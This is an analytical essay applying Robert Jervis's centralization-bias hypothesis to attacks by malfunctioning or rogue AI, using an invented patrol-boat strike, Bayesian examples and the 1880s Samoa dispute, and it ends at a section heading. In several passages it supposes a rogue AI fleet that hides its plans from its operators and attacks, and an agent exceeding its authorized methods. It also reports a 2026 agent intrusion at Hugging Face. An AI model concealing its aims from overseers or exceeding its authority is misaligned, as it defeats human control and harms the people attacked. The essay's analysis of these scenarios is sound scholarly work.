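# The tendency to see adversary actions as centrally planned, and what it implies for attacks by malfunctioning or rogue AI

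## What Jervis claimed, and the distinctions needed to test it

Governments tend to see the acts of other governments as more unified, planned and centrally directed than they are. The American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed this in 1968, as one of fourteen hypotheses about how states misread each other, and later called it the perception of centralization. Centralization bias is a shorter name for it. Jervis had human subordinates in mind, such as an official abroad who ignores instructions from home. Armed forces now also use AI systems, some of which can select targets and fire without waiting for a person. These AI systems can do harm that nobody in the government chose.

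In an invented case, an uncrewed patrol boat belonging to State A fires two missiles at a coastguard ship of State B and kills nine people. Boats of this type can fire without an operator's approval. Two days earlier, A's president had threatened B over fishing rights, and on the morning of the strike A's navy had jammed radio signals in the area, as it does every few weeks. A's foreign ministry says the software failed. B's cabinet knows the boat was A's, but has to decide whether A's leaders ordered the strike.

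### Hypotheses 9 and 11

The ninth hypothesis in Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". This claim has separate parts, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

One part of the claim is that observers fit too many events into a single pattern and are slow to admit that a particular incident falls outside their theory. B's analysts might treat the threat, the jamming and the missiles as stages of one operation, although the jamming was routine and would have happened anyway.

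Observers also overestimate how united the people on the other side are. B's cabinet may think A's president, admirals and diplomats agree, when the navy sent the boats to sea over the foreign ministry's objections.

Jervis also thought that observers overrate the coherence of the other side's policy. Coherence differs from unity, since leaders can agree with each other and still change course every month. He thought observers underrate how much of a policy comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings inside the government, and subordinates who do not follow instructions. The patrol boat example is closest to the last of these.

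Jervis's explanation is mostly about information. Outsiders do not know the details of how another state makes policy. They see "only the finished product", and they find it simpler to construct a rational explanation for it, even though they know that such an explanation could not account for their own government's policies. This does not require hatred or panic, so if Jervis is right, the bias should also appear between groups that are not at war. In a footnote he cited two reports that it does. In labour disputes, each side may wrongly believe that the other is controlled from above, by the union's international office or the company's headquarters. In the US House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans both tend to see the other party as more disciplined and united. The two parties cannot both be right, so the House example reveals a mistake without the need for archival evidence.

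Unfamiliarity also lies behind Hypothesis 10, that a state mistakes the view of the other side's foreign office for that of the whole government. Allied governments in 1918 wrongly thought Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to the minority in favour. Jervis added that Germany and Japan sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies more effectively. So when A's foreign ministry blames the software, B learns less than it might seem, because the diplomats may be sincere but uninformed.

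Hypothesis 11 concerns what the other side wanted, whereas Hypothesis 9 concerns who made the decision. Jervis argued that when others do something we like, we give our own influence too much credit. He cited American representatives in revolutionary Russia who protested against Bolshevik decisions and, when the Soviets changed position, believed their protests were largely responsible. When others do something we dislike, we attribute it to their own motives. If the act injures or threatens us, we are "apt to believe that such was the other's purpose". We are also slow to see that the other side may be reacting to us, and Jervis thought the most common failure of this kind was not noticing that the other side was afraid.

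The two hypotheses usually favour the same conclusion, that A's leaders ordered the strike to hurt B, but an order from the leaders and an intent to harm can each exist without the other. A's leaders might order an attack on a suspected smuggler that hits the coastguard by mistake, in which case they did not intend the harm. A fleet commander might intend all nine deaths but have no order for any of them. An experiment that asks people whether some harm was intentional therefore tests Hypothesis 11, and bears on Hypothesis 9 only if they have the leadership in mind when they answer.

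Jervis's claims were not well supported in 1968, and he called the article a research note. Its evidence consists of examples, including a dispute over Samoa in which Washington and Berlin each mistook the actions of the other's unruly agents for official policy. He did not count how often governments got such judgments right or wrong. He also suggested that the tendency varies in strength. Soviet leaders seemed to him to hold an extreme version of it consciously, believing that nothing is accidental.

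Jervis also warned against calling every misreading a cognitive distortion. An observer using one eye cannot tell a nearby golf ball from a basketball further away, because both cast the same image on the retina, and nobody would call a wrong guess a bias. Jervis wrote that evidence about other states' intentions is nearly always this ambiguous, so one cabinet's mistaken conclusion that its rival ordered an attack is very little evidence of bias. Showing bias requires showing either that errors lean in one direction or that people hold a conclusion more firmly than their evidence allows.

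### What the 1976 book added

Eight years later, Jervis gave the idea its own chapter in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, with a new edition in 2017). According to passages collected in Domsalla, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, he expanded the list of things that observers overlook to include accidents, coincidences, unintended consequences and small causes with large effects. He also wrote, "Like confusion, stupidity is rarely given its due." Leaders, he argued, also exaggerate how far their foreign counterparts have the information and power to impose their wishes on every part of their own governments.

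More surprisingly, Jervis argued that governments also misjudge their own side's actions. Decision-makers know that their own policy comes out of bargaining and that their departments have different aims, but they overestimate their control over what happens after the decision. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, Jervis wrote, they assume that their agents act as instructed. In the patrol boat example, A's leaders may therefore be mistaken too. A's president may suppose that the boat followed its rules of engagement, conclude that the coastguard ship must have provoked it, and say so in public. B would then hear A's leaders defend a strike that those leaders had never ordered.

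According to reading notes in Yuqi's *preception and misperception in IP* (2021), the chapter also said that outsiders overrate an alliance's cohesion more than its members do, and that hostile blocs overrate each other's cohesion. This would fit the explanation that people overrate cohesion because they are unfamiliar with the group.

Jervis listed several consequences. Domsalla quotes at length the one about prediction. If an observer infers a plan from the other side's past actions and projects it forward, the forecast will mislead whenever the behaviour came from shifting bargains, ad hoc decisions and uncoordinated acts. Yuqi notes two more, reduced effectiveness and "illusory incompatibility". Reduced effectiveness presumably refers to the observer's own policy, which is aimed at a planner who does not exist. "Illusory incompatibility" probably means a conflict of aims that the observer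 wrongly infers from the supposed plan. In the invented case, B might conclude from the strike that A means to drive it out of the fishing grounds, and begin to prepare for that.

### Heuer's version for intelligence analysts

Richards Heuer brought the idea to working intelligence officers in a series of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The agency published them together as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999), which describes a "bias favoring perception of centralized direction".

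Heuer treated the tendency to see central planning as closely related to the habit of finding causes in random events. During the Second World War, Londoners saw patterns in where German bombs fell, and some used them to decide where to live and when to take shelter. Later examination found that the distribution of hits was close to random. Heuer remarked that the Germans presumably did intend a pattern, but their purposes changed over time and they did not always achieve them. So even a campaign that leaders did order may produce results that reveal little about the plan.

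Heuer adds two reasons to Jervis's account of why the bias persists. Analysts know that blunders, badly executed orders and standard procedures applied in the wrong circumstances cause much of what governments do, but evidence of these causes usually emerges years later, in memoirs and released documents. On the day of the strike, an analyst who thinks it was a blunder has almost nothing to cite, while a colleague who thinks it was planned can cite the president's threat. Heuer also noted that people expect a cause to resemble its effect, so large events seem to require large causes. A mislabelled radar image seems too small a cause for nine deaths and a possible war.

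He then set out what happens to analysts who assume a logical, centrally directed plan:

- They form expectations about the foreign government that it may not fulfil, because its behaviour came from inconsistent values, bureaucratic bargaining or sheer confusion.
- They draw sweeping conclusions from isolated statements or actions by officials who may be acting on their own.
- They overestimate the ability of the United States to influence what the other government does.
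- They read inconsistent policies as duplicity, when weak leadership, vacillation or bargaining among rival interests produced them.

Overestimating influence matters for AI attacks because B may threaten A's leaders with retaliation unless the attacks stop, and the threat will do no good if those leaders cannot control the boats. Misreading inconsistency is more troublesome because it keeps the bias from being corrected. Suppose A's foreign ministry apologizes while A's navy keeps the same boats at sea. We would expect this from a divided or muddled government, but an analyst who assumes central direction will think the apology is meant to buy time.

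Heuer's section adds little independent evidence, though, because it quotes Jervis's 1976 book for the central claim and refers readers to it for historical examples. Heuer was also candid about the claim's limits. He thought most analysts are not especially prone to conspiracy theories, despite, or perhaps because of, seeing more real plots than other people do. He wrote that the bias "presumably" affects their judgment in many small ways, but this was an expert's guess because he had not measured the effect.

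### Ordered and unordered acts

Testing these claims requires defining what the victim is supposed to get right. An ordered act is one that the state's leadership chose or knowingly authorized. An unordered act is one by the state's people or machines that the leadership did not choose, and it can come about in four ways. The same strike on a coastguard ship could be any of the following.

| Kind of act | What happened in State A | Whose aim the strike served |
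|---|---|---|
| Ordered act | The president approved an attack on the ship | The leadership's |
| Disobedience | A fleet commander with orders to hold fire set the boat to attack | The commander's |
| Human error | A technician loaded the wrong map of the patrol zone | Nobody's |
| AI malfunction | The boat's software took the coastguard ship for a warship about to attack | Nobody's |
| Rogue AI | The AI system that runs the patrol fleet formed a plan of its own and hid it from its operators | The AI system's |

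An AI malfunction is harm that results when a system fails at the task it was given. A rogue AI is a system that competently pursues aims its operators did not give it and would not approve. The difference matters for Hypothesis 9 because only the rogue system's attack is planned. A victim who sees a plan behind a malfunction has imagined it. A victim of a rogue attack who notices the timing, the coordination between boats and the concealment is reading the evidence correctly, and errs only in concluding that the adversary's leaders planned it. Past cases of disobedient officers are therefore the closer precedent for rogue AI, and past accidents are the closer precedent for malfunction.

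Some cases are harder to classify. If A's leaders told the boats to fire on any ship that crossed a certain boundary, and the coastguard ship crossed it, the strike was ordered, even if no minister knew about it at the time. If they sent the boats out knowing that the software sometimes misidentified ships, a strike on a misidentified ship was still unordered, because they accepted the risk of an attack but did not choose it. B may be just as angry about it, and with reason. But if they loosened their control in the hope that a boat would attack and they could disown it, they chose the attack, so it counts as ordered.

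### Three questions and two predictions

B's cabinet has to decide which state the attack came from, whether that state's leaders ordered it, and how to respond. These questions are easy to confuse, and the word "attribution" adds to the confusion because security specialists use it for tracing an attack to its source, while psychologists use it for explaining why someone acted. In the invented case, B already knows the attack came from A's boat. After a cyberattack, B might not know the source. But even if B traced an attack with certainty to A's boat or servers, it still wouldn't know whether A's president had approved it.

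A record of retaliation, or a survey that measures support for retaliation, cannot by itself show what anyone believed about whether a strike was ordered. B might think the strike was a malfunction and retaliate anyway, to satisfy an angry public or to make A more careful with its software. Or B might be certain that A's president gave the order but publicly accept the software explanation to avoid a war. Jervis noted that the demands of leadership can lead decision-makers to voice fewer doubts than they have. He also pointed out that a government that overrates others' hostility would not necessarily gain by correcting itself, because it may fear trusting an enemy more than it fears a needless arms race.

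Two predictions about AI follow from this material, and they point in opposite directions.

If Hypothesis 9 extends to machines, the victim of a genuine AI malfunction, or of rogue AI, will mistake it for an ordered act more often than the evidence warrants. The extension seems natural, because B's cabinet knows little about how A's ministries bargain and even less about how A's targeting software works, and a weapon seems likely to do what its owner wants. But Jervis wrote about human subordinates, and the hypothesis may not hold for machines. Because computer faults are familiar, a cabinet might find a software fault easier to believe in than a mutinous admiral, in which case the bias would be weaker for AI than for people.

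The other prediction is that once rogue AI is a familiar idea, victims will start to make the reverse error and mistake an ordered attack for an accident or for the work of a disobedient faction or a rogue AI. This too has a basis in the 1968 article, whose Hypothesis 1 is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, and rely on those theories more the more ambiguous the information is. A cabinet that has heard for years about AI systems escaping control already has such a theory, and an attacker who knows this has a strong reason to blame a rogue AI.

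Cases in which victims blamed the leadership for acts it had not ordered would support the first prediction, and cases in which victims excused acts it had ordered would support the second. Both predictions could be true, of different governments or of the same government at different times. A government that only becomes more willing to believe in malfunctions will blame fewer innocent rivals but excuse more guilty ones. To reduce both errors, it would have to get better at telling ordered acts from unordered ones.

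## Theory: when it is reasonable to assume that an attack was ordered

Most hostile acts by states may well be ordered, since armed forces work hard to ensure that their weapons fire when a commander wants them to and only then. Suppose nine in ten attacks by State A's boats follow from a decision by A's leaders. If B's cabinet knows only that one of those boats has hit B's coastguard ship, it should think an order very likely. Its reasoning will be sound, even though one time in ten it will see a plan where none existed, as Hypothesis 9 predicts. Assuming an order is a bias only when the cabinet is more confident than the evidence justifies, so a test of Jervis's claim needs a way to work out how much confidence is justified.

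### Bayes' rule and the patrol boat

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that tells us how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. We start with the base rate, which here is the share of such strikes that nobody in the leadership ordered. Then we ask how probable the new evidence would be if the strike was unordered, and how probable it would be if the leaders ordered it. In symbols, with U for an unordered act, O for an ordered act and E for the evidence:

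P(U | E) = P(E | U) × P(U) / [P(E | U) × P(U) + P(E | O) × P(O)]

P(U) is the chance, before we consider the evidence E, that the act was unordered. P(U | E) is that chance after we consider E, and P(E | U) is the chance of seeing E if the act was unordered.

Suppose that in the patrol boat case A has 100 uncrewed boats, and each attacks by mistake about once in a thousand years of service. Together they make about one mistaken attack every ten years. Suppose also that A's leaders order nine attacks in the same ten years. If we ignore disobedience and other causes for now, the base rate of unordered attacks is 10%.

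B then learns that the strike was militarily pointless, because the coastguard ship posed no threat and A gained nothing by hitting it. B's analysts estimate that 60% of malfunctions would hit a pointless target, but only 10% of ordered attacks would. Out of 100 strikes, then, 10 are malfunctions, of which 6 are pointless, and 90 are ordered, of which 9 are pointless. Six of the 15 pointless strikes are malfunctions, so the chance that this one was unordered has risen from 10% to 40%. The formula gives the same answer:

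0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

A pointless target is six times as probable under a malfunction as under an order, so the likelihood ratio is six. That is fairly strong evidence of a malfunction, but an order is still more likely because its base rate is so much higher. An analyst who concludes from the pointless target alone that the strike must have been a malfunction has forgotten that base rate, though the evidence should still lower the chance of an order below 90%.

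If A buys 500 more boats of the same design, its 600 boats will make six mistaken attacks every ten years, against the same nine ordered ones, and the base rate of unordered attacks will rise to 40%. Out of 100 strikes, 24 of the 40 malfunctions will be pointless, as will 6 of the 60 ordered attacks. The chance that a pointless strike was unordered is then 24 in 30, or 80%. The sensible conclusion about the same strike has changed because A has more boats that can malfunction, even though each boat is as reliable as before. If A's leaders ordered fewer attacks, accidents would also make up a larger share of the total.

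A's denial is also evidence. If A's foreign ministry would blame the software after 90% of real malfunctions and 60% of ordered attacks, the denial favors a malfunction by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. With the smaller fleet, this would raise the chance of a malfunction from 40% to 50%, so B should give the denial some weight, but not much.

A real cabinet would have to guess most of these figures. It could take its base rate from all missile strikes by all navies, from strikes by uncrewed boats, or from A's boats alone, and a new weapon has almost no record. The likelihoods are also open to dispute. Someone in B's cabinet might argue that A's leaders would choose a pointless target on purpose so that they could disown the attack. If that makes a pointless target 30% likely under an order, the likelihood ratio falls from six to two, and with the smaller fleet the chance of a malfunction is only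 about 18%. Bayes' rule can't settle this argument, but the cabinet can use it to identify which numbers the two sides disagree about.

### Why rogue AI looks like policy

A malfunction often gives itself away by being pointless or badly timed. Rogue AI may not, since its attack really is planned.

Suppose three of A's boats strike within a minute of each other, while false position reports hide their approach. Assume that half of ordered attacks and half of rogue AI attacks would look like this, but only one malfunction in a hundred would. B's cabinet initially assigns a 90% probability to an order, 8% to a malfunction and 2% to rogue AI.

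| Explanation | Chance before | How likely such an attack is under it | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered act | 90% | 50% | 97.7% |
| AI malfunction | 8% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Rogue AI | 2% | 50% | 2.2% |

The coordination almost rules out a malfunction, and nearly all of the probability that B had given to malfunction shifts to an order. The coordination is equally likely under an order and under rogue AI (a likelihood ratio of one), so an order remains 45 times as likely as rogue AI. If a rogue AI carried out the attack, B's cabinet is now 98% sure, wrongly, that the attack was ordered, even though it made no mistake in its reasoning.

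B's conclusion about rogue AI therefore depends almost entirely on what it believed beforehand. A cabinet that initially put the chance of rogue AI at 30% would end at about a third. Two governments with different initial estimates could study the same wreckage and radar tracks, reason correctly, and never agree.

Some acts fall between an order and a rogue plan. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal that an AI system has escaped control, reports that the line between human-directed and autonomous activity is blurred in practice. One expert interviewed for the study expected many incidents in which a person gives an AI agent a broad task and the agent uses methods that nobody authorized. For example, A's leaders might tell the system that runs the patrol fleet to keep foreign ships out of the fishing grounds, and the system might sink one. The leaders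 did not choose that attack, but it serves their policy, so B could understand A's motives perfectly and still wrongly conclude that the leaders ordered it.

A victim can learn a lot about an attack without learning whether anyone ordered it, as happened after an intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. By 16 July, according to Cyber Daily, it had concluded that an autonomous agent framework ran the campaign, and that this matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. It was right that agents ran the attack, but it had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*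 (2026). The answer came on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved, as Fortune (2026) recounts.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls Hugging Face one of OpenAI's competitors, so a suspicious investigator could also have found a motive for OpenAI to order the attack. The case is only a rough guide to what states would do, because OpenAI came forward within days and the two companies were not enemies. A government that had ordered an attack might also say that its AI had acted without orders, so the victim would have to give that claim less weight.

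Fighting between A's navy and the boats would be better evidence. If the navy tries to sink the boats, or the boats fire on A's ships too, rogue AI becomes much more likely, because neither would usually happen if A's government had ordered the attack. This evidence may come late or not at all. If A's engineers shut the system down quietly, B will see only that the attacks have stopped, which would also happen if A's president had called them off.

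### When retaliation pays despite doubt

B's response should depend on how harmful each mistake would be as well as on how likely it is. Suppose that ignoring an ordered attack would be five times as harmful to B as retaliating for an attack that nobody ordered, because A's leaders would learn that they could strike again. Let p be the probability that the attack was ordered, and set the harm of a mistaken retaliation at 1. The expected harm is then 5p if B holds back and 1 − p if B retaliates, so retaliating is less harmful in expectation when p is more than one in six, or about 17%.

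After the pointless strike, the chance of an order was 60% when A had 100 boats and 20% when it had 600. Both figures are above 17%, so B would do better to act as if A's president had ordered the strike. With the larger fleet, this is true even if B's cabinet correctly believes that a malfunction was four times as likely as an order. A harsh response therefore does not prove that the belief behind it is biased. B would do better to hold back after this strike only if the base rate of unordered attacks were above about 45%.

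Jervis made a similar point about his Hypothesis 8, that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. One reason he gave is that they often feel they are "playing it safe" when they "believe and act as though the other state were hostile" in doubtful cases. The arithmetic can justify acting as though A's leaders gave the order, but not believing that they did. A cabinet that moves from 20% to near certainty without new evidence will make mistakes in other decisions that depend on the same figure, such as whether a threat to A's president would stop the next attack.

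The result also depends heavily on the ratio of five to one. If ignoring an ordered attack were only three times as bad as retaliating by mistake, the threshold would be 25%, and B should hold back when A has 600 boats. If a mistaken retaliation might start a nuclear war, and was therefore five times as bad as ignoring an ordered attack, B should hold back unless the chance that A ordered the attack exceeded five in six, so even the 60% chance with the smaller fleet would not be enough.

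People who want to act firmly may underestimate the harm a mistake would do. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) cites Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, who argued that America should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, it would only have wasted some money. His argument leaves out how the other side reacts. Jervis observed that statesmen with peaceful intentions assume that others recognize those intentions and will not feel threatened. In the invented case, A's leaders know that they ordered nothing, so B's retaliation will look to them like an unprovoked attack, and they have a threshold of their own.

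The consequences of retaliating are different again if a rogue AI carried out the attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to do this. Punishing A would then do nothing to deter the system that carried out the attack, and B might lose the help of the people who know most about how to stop it. Retaliation could still help by pushing A and other states to control their systems more tightly.

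B can also put its forces on alert, demand the boat's software logs and wait a day. This is better than either retaliating or letting the matter drop if the delay would do little harm and B can likely tell from the logs whether the attack was a malfunction or was ordered. If B fears a second wave within the hour, it has to decide based on what it already knows.

### Governments as single actors

In the arithmetic so far, A's leadership is one mind that either gave an order or did not. Graham Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that most analysts, usually without noticing, think of a foreign government as a single rational actor with one set of goals. When the government does something, they look for a goal that the act would serve well and infer that the government had that goal. One of his examples was the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, who saw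 that the Soviets had 200 large missiles, the SS-9s, and said there was "no question about it" that they wanted to be able to win a nuclear war by striking first.

Allison described two other models. In his organizational model, a government is a loose collection of large bodies, such as navies and intelligence agencies, that work by routine. Leaders can start a routine but can do little to change it at short notice, so the best guide to what a navy will do tomorrow is what it is doing now. In his model of bureaucratic politics, officials with different jobs and aims bargain with each other, and the outcome may be something that none of them would have chosen. "Action does not presuppose intention," he wrote. He thought that the Soviet Union's testing of multiple warheads for the SS-9 very likely reflected the interests of its research and development organizations, while others saw a Soviet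 decision to seek a first-strike weapon.

He illustrated the three models by imagining someone watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer would naturally assume one player with a plan. After several games, the viewer might begin to suspect that separate organizations were moving their own pieces by fixed routines, or that several players were bargaining over each move. B's cabinet has seen only one strike, which is too few to reveal such a pattern.

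These models do not separate ordered acts from unordered ones. A's president might approve an attack only after weeks of bargaining between admirals and diplomats, and it would still be an ordered attack. The organizational model does give B a better way to estimate the base rate. Allison thought that the risk of nuclear attack depended critically on the enemy's control system, meaning the mechanisms and procedures that determine who can launch and when. By the same reasoning, B should want to know whether A's boats can fire without an operator, and how often they have nearly done so.

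There is still a good case for the single-actor assumption. Allison himself accepted that it is a useful summary of government behaviour for some purposes. He also saw a crisis decision by a small group under extreme threat as a model case for it, and leaders presumably watch decisions to attack another state more closely than most. The alternatives require information that outsiders rarely have. Allison admitted that the demands of the bureaucratic model are "often overwhelming", and a cabinet that guesses at quarrels inside A's navy from a few rumours may do worse than one that assumes the attack was ordered.

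In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis reported research that supports this worry. People who had received a little clinical training in judging others' psychological states made more errors than before, because they wrongly thought they could now detect many peculiar conditions. He also defended explaining away awkward facts up to a point, though he said nobody could specify that point precisely. Scientists do this every day, because they would make no progress if they revised their theories after each odd laboratory reading. If A's leaders have ordered nearly every attack so far, one strange strike should not persuade B that A has lost control of its fleet.

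The assumption is least reliable for details. During the missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered the US Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. According to published accounts, the navy obeyed. Allison concluded that one destroyer had probably been on the original line, 500 miles out, based on when and where its crew boarded a ship. He conceded that his account was partly speculative. If he was right, a Soviet analyst who assumed that Kennedy had chosen the line's position would have been mistaken, although Kennedy had certainly ordered the blockade. The reason one of A's boats fired on one ship on one morning is also a detail of this kind.

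Allison also gave examples of failed forecasts. In the mid-1950s, single-actor reasoning led American analysts to predict that the Soviet Union would quickly build a large force of long-range bombers, and a few years later to predict the same for intercontinental missiles. Both forecasts were far too high. Allison pointed out that the Soviet air force was weak within the military, and that until 1960 the army controlled the missiles and had little interest in targets on another continent. But he chose these examples himself, and he described his accounts of the crisis as exercises in producing hypotheses more than in testing them.

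The single-actor assumption is also very hard to refute. Allison remarked that an imaginative analyst should always be able to construct some rationale for whatever a government does. If B's analysts can find a motive for 95% of ordered attacks and for 95% of malfunctions, the likelihood ratio is one, and finding a motive is not evidence either way. It will still seem like evidence to them. For example, they may decide that A deliberately made a pointless strike on a harmless ship to send a warning.

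Having thought of this, they may raise their estimate of how often an ordered attack would look pointless. If they raise it from 10% to 60%, the strike no longer favours either explanation, and with the smaller fleet the chance of a malfunction stays at 10% when it should have risen to 40%. The revision would be fair if they had expected pointless attacks from A all along, but if they make it only because the evidence doesn't fit, they are protecting the conclusion they started with.

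Analysts can become overconfident in another way. Jervis pointed out that people who fit events into their existing beliefs do not realize they are doing so, and then count each event as independent support for those beliefs. B's analysts may think they have three separate signs of a plan when the jamming and the missiles look deliberate only because of the president's threat.

### What would count as evidence of bias

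A collection of cases in which governments mistook accidents for policy cannot establish a bias, even if nobody can find a mistake in the other direction. Of the 100 strikes by A's smaller fleet, 90 were ordered and ten were accidents. The best possible guesser would say "ordered" every time, because an order is the more likely explanation even for the pointless strikes. All ten of the guesser's mistakes would therefore treat an accident as policy. A historian who collected only those ten would seem to have strong evidence of centralization bias, even though the guesser reasoned perfectly. To judge whether the guesser was biased, the historian would also need the 90 strikes that the guesser got right.

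One wrong judgment proves little, as Jervis pointed out in 1988, because something that is 90% likely should still fail to happen one time in ten. With enough cases, a researcher could check whether about 60% of the strikes that officials judged 60% likely to have been ordered were in fact ordered. Laboratory researchers have done this for general knowledge, and Jervis reported that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer, it does so only about 75% of the time. Comparable figures for attacks would be hard to get, because governments seldom write down probabilities and do not always say what they believe.

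Historians can instead ask whether officials reasoned well from what they knew at the time, which is fairer to the officials but harder to judge. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, judged Hitler's aims correctly soon after Hitler took power, but Jervis doubted that Vansittart had better evidence or arguments than those who disagreed with him. In Jervis's account, Churchill and Chamberlain both fitted each new fact about Germany into what they already believed. Stubbornness alone is therefore poor evidence of bias, because officials who turn out to be right are often stubborn too.

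Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher can supply the numbers. Suppose participants are told that 10% of such attacks are unordered, and that a pointless target is 60% likely if the attack was a malfunction and 10% likely if it was ordered. On learning that the target was pointless, they should put the chance that the attack was unordered at 40%. If they answer 15% on average, they are leaning towards an order. But they might be slow to change their minds about anything, so the researcher could give a second group evidence that points just as strongly towards an order. If the second group responds fully to that evidence while the first barely responds to signs of an accident, the problem is specific to accidents.

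Even this would not distinguish centralization bias from distrust of a rival, which belongs under Hypothesis 8. Friendly acts would help separate the two. If A's boats rescue some of B's fishermen, people with a centralization bias should be too quick to assume that A's president ordered the rescue, while people who merely distrust A should not.

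## Cases in which governments took accidents and unauthorised acts for policy

Historical cases lack the known odds of an experiment, but they involve governments that had real wars to avoid. In each of four well-known disputes, at least one government treated an accident or an unauthorized act as the other side's policy, or said that it did: the quarrel over Samoa in the 1880s, the U-2 flights of the Cuban missile crisis, the loss of a Korean airliner in 1983 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

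### Samoa, 1885 to 1889

Germany, Britain and the United States all had consuls and traders in Samoa, a group of islands in the South Pacific, and sometimes sent warships there. German firms did most of the business. News could take weeks to reach the three governments, so the consuls often acted before telling them.

Jervis used the dispute to illustrate his Hypothesis 7, that an act may convey the wrong message because it does not turn out as planned. In his account, the American and German governments each assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy. Each would then have thought the other was answering friendliness with hostility.

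Some of the historical record fits this account. In January 1885 the German consul, Otto Stübel, had sailors occupy the seat of the Samoan government and raise the German war flag. According to *Samoa Remains a Source of International Tension*, a chapter of *Pacific Strife*, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, reminded his navy in February that it was not there to establish a protectorate, and assured London that he had never ordered the flag-raising. In May 1886 the American consul went further and declared Samoa an American protectorate, but Washington disavowed him.

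In August 1887, however, Bismarck did order an attack, sending a naval squadron against the Samoan king, Malietoa Laupepa, whom Britain and the United States recognized. The Germans timed its arrival for a week when no British or American warship was in Samoan waters and the mail boat had just left, so that news would be slow to get out. They declared war on the king, deported him and put a rival in his place. So when the next provocation came, the Americans had recently experienced one that Berlin had planned.

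In December 1888, after a rebellion against Samoa's new king, the new German consul, Wilhelm Knappe, had sailors put ashore. The rebels ambushed them, killing about 16 and seriously wounding 30. On 19 January 1889 Knappe issued a *Proclamation of state of war for the Samoan islands*, claimed authority over British and American residents, and demanded that Germany take over the administration of the islands. On 31 January Bismarck telegraphed Knappe that the demand was outside his instructions and Germany's aims, and told him to withdraw it at once. Bismarck later wrote that Knappe had also started the December fighting without authorization.

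According to a newspaper report of 16 January headed *Bayard to Bismarck, Greeting*, President Grover Cleveland had already told Congress that Germany professed to respect the native government and its treaties, but that its actions in Samoa indicated a desire for dominance. He cited the way German officials and residents on the islands treated the Samoans. Harold Sewall, the American consul, mistakenly inferred a joint British and German plan from a real negotiation and the conduct of an unfriendly British colleague. As the New Zealand newspaper the *Press* reported in *The Samoan Question* (1889), he told a Senate committee that the British consul had been working for the Germans for three years. He believed that Britain had agreed to let Germany have Samoa in return for Tonga and, eventually, Hawaii. The two governments had discussed Tonga and Samoa together in 1887 but could not agree,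 and in late January 1889 the British prime minister told the German ambassador that Britain was entirely neutral in the fighting.

The US secretary of state, Thomas Bayard, was more careful. When he learned on 31 January that Knappe had declared martial law, he immediately told the American minister in Berlin, George Pendleton, to raise the matter there. In a letter that day to the German minister in Washington, *Mr. Bayard to Count von Arco-Valley*, he explained that he had done so because he did not know how much authority the consul would claim. Pendleton's reply the next day, *Mr. Pendleton to Mr. Bayard* (1889), records that before he could deliver his protest, the German foreign secretary told him that Knappe had acted against instructions, and that Berlin regretted this and had rebuked the consul.

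According to the *New Zealand Herald*'s *Germany and Samoa* (1889), German officials in turn accused the American vice-consul and a US naval captain in early January of starting the rising by supplying the rebels with rifles. The German minister also complained that an American named Klein had led the ambush. In a letter of 12 January, also titled *Mr. Bayard to Count von Arco-Valley*, Bayard replied that he had no reason to think Klein was an American citizen and was certain Klein had never acted with American authority.

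Yet a year earlier Bismarck had suggested the opposite of Hypothesis 9. In *Prince von Bismarck to Baron von Zedtwitz*, a note that his envoy left at the State Department in December 1887, he reviewed seven years of anti-German conduct by American consuls and supposed that it came from their "personal disposition", not their instructions. He may have said this out of tact, since blaming the consuls let Washington correct them without admitting anything. But he also had good reason to believe they had acted on their own, because he knew that Washington had disavowed one of them.

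It is hard to say how much of Germany's conduct in 1889 was unauthorized. Berlin had informed Washington of a state of war with Samoa on 10 January, nine days before the proclamation that Bismarck later called arbitrary, and at least one newspaper noticed the discrepancy at the time. Bismarck also published his rebukes shortly before a conference at which he needed American goodwill. A change in the navy's rules is better evidence that he had lost control. An imperial decree made the change in March, and Bismarck sent it to all German consuls in April. Under the new rules, when a consul asked a naval commander to take warlike action, the commander had to weigh the legal and political consequences himself unless the consul could show authorization from the Foreign Office. Bismarck would have had less reason to do this if he had only been pretending to have been disobeyed.

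In response, a US Senate committee favoured forcible intervention, Congress voted money to protect American interests, and Cleveland sent two more warships. By March, three American, three German and one British warship were in the harbour at Apia, ready to fight. A hurricane destroyed all but the British ship and killed 210 Germans and Americans. The three powers then met in Berlin and agreed on a joint protectorate.

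Cleveland may have been wrong about who ordered particular acts, but his wider conclusion was sound, because Germany did want to dominate Samoa. The example therefore supports Jervis's point less than his summary suggests. The German chancellor attributed American provocations to the consuls, at least on paper, and the American secretary of state asked Berlin before deciding how to interpret a German provocation.

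### Two U-2 flights on 27 October 1962

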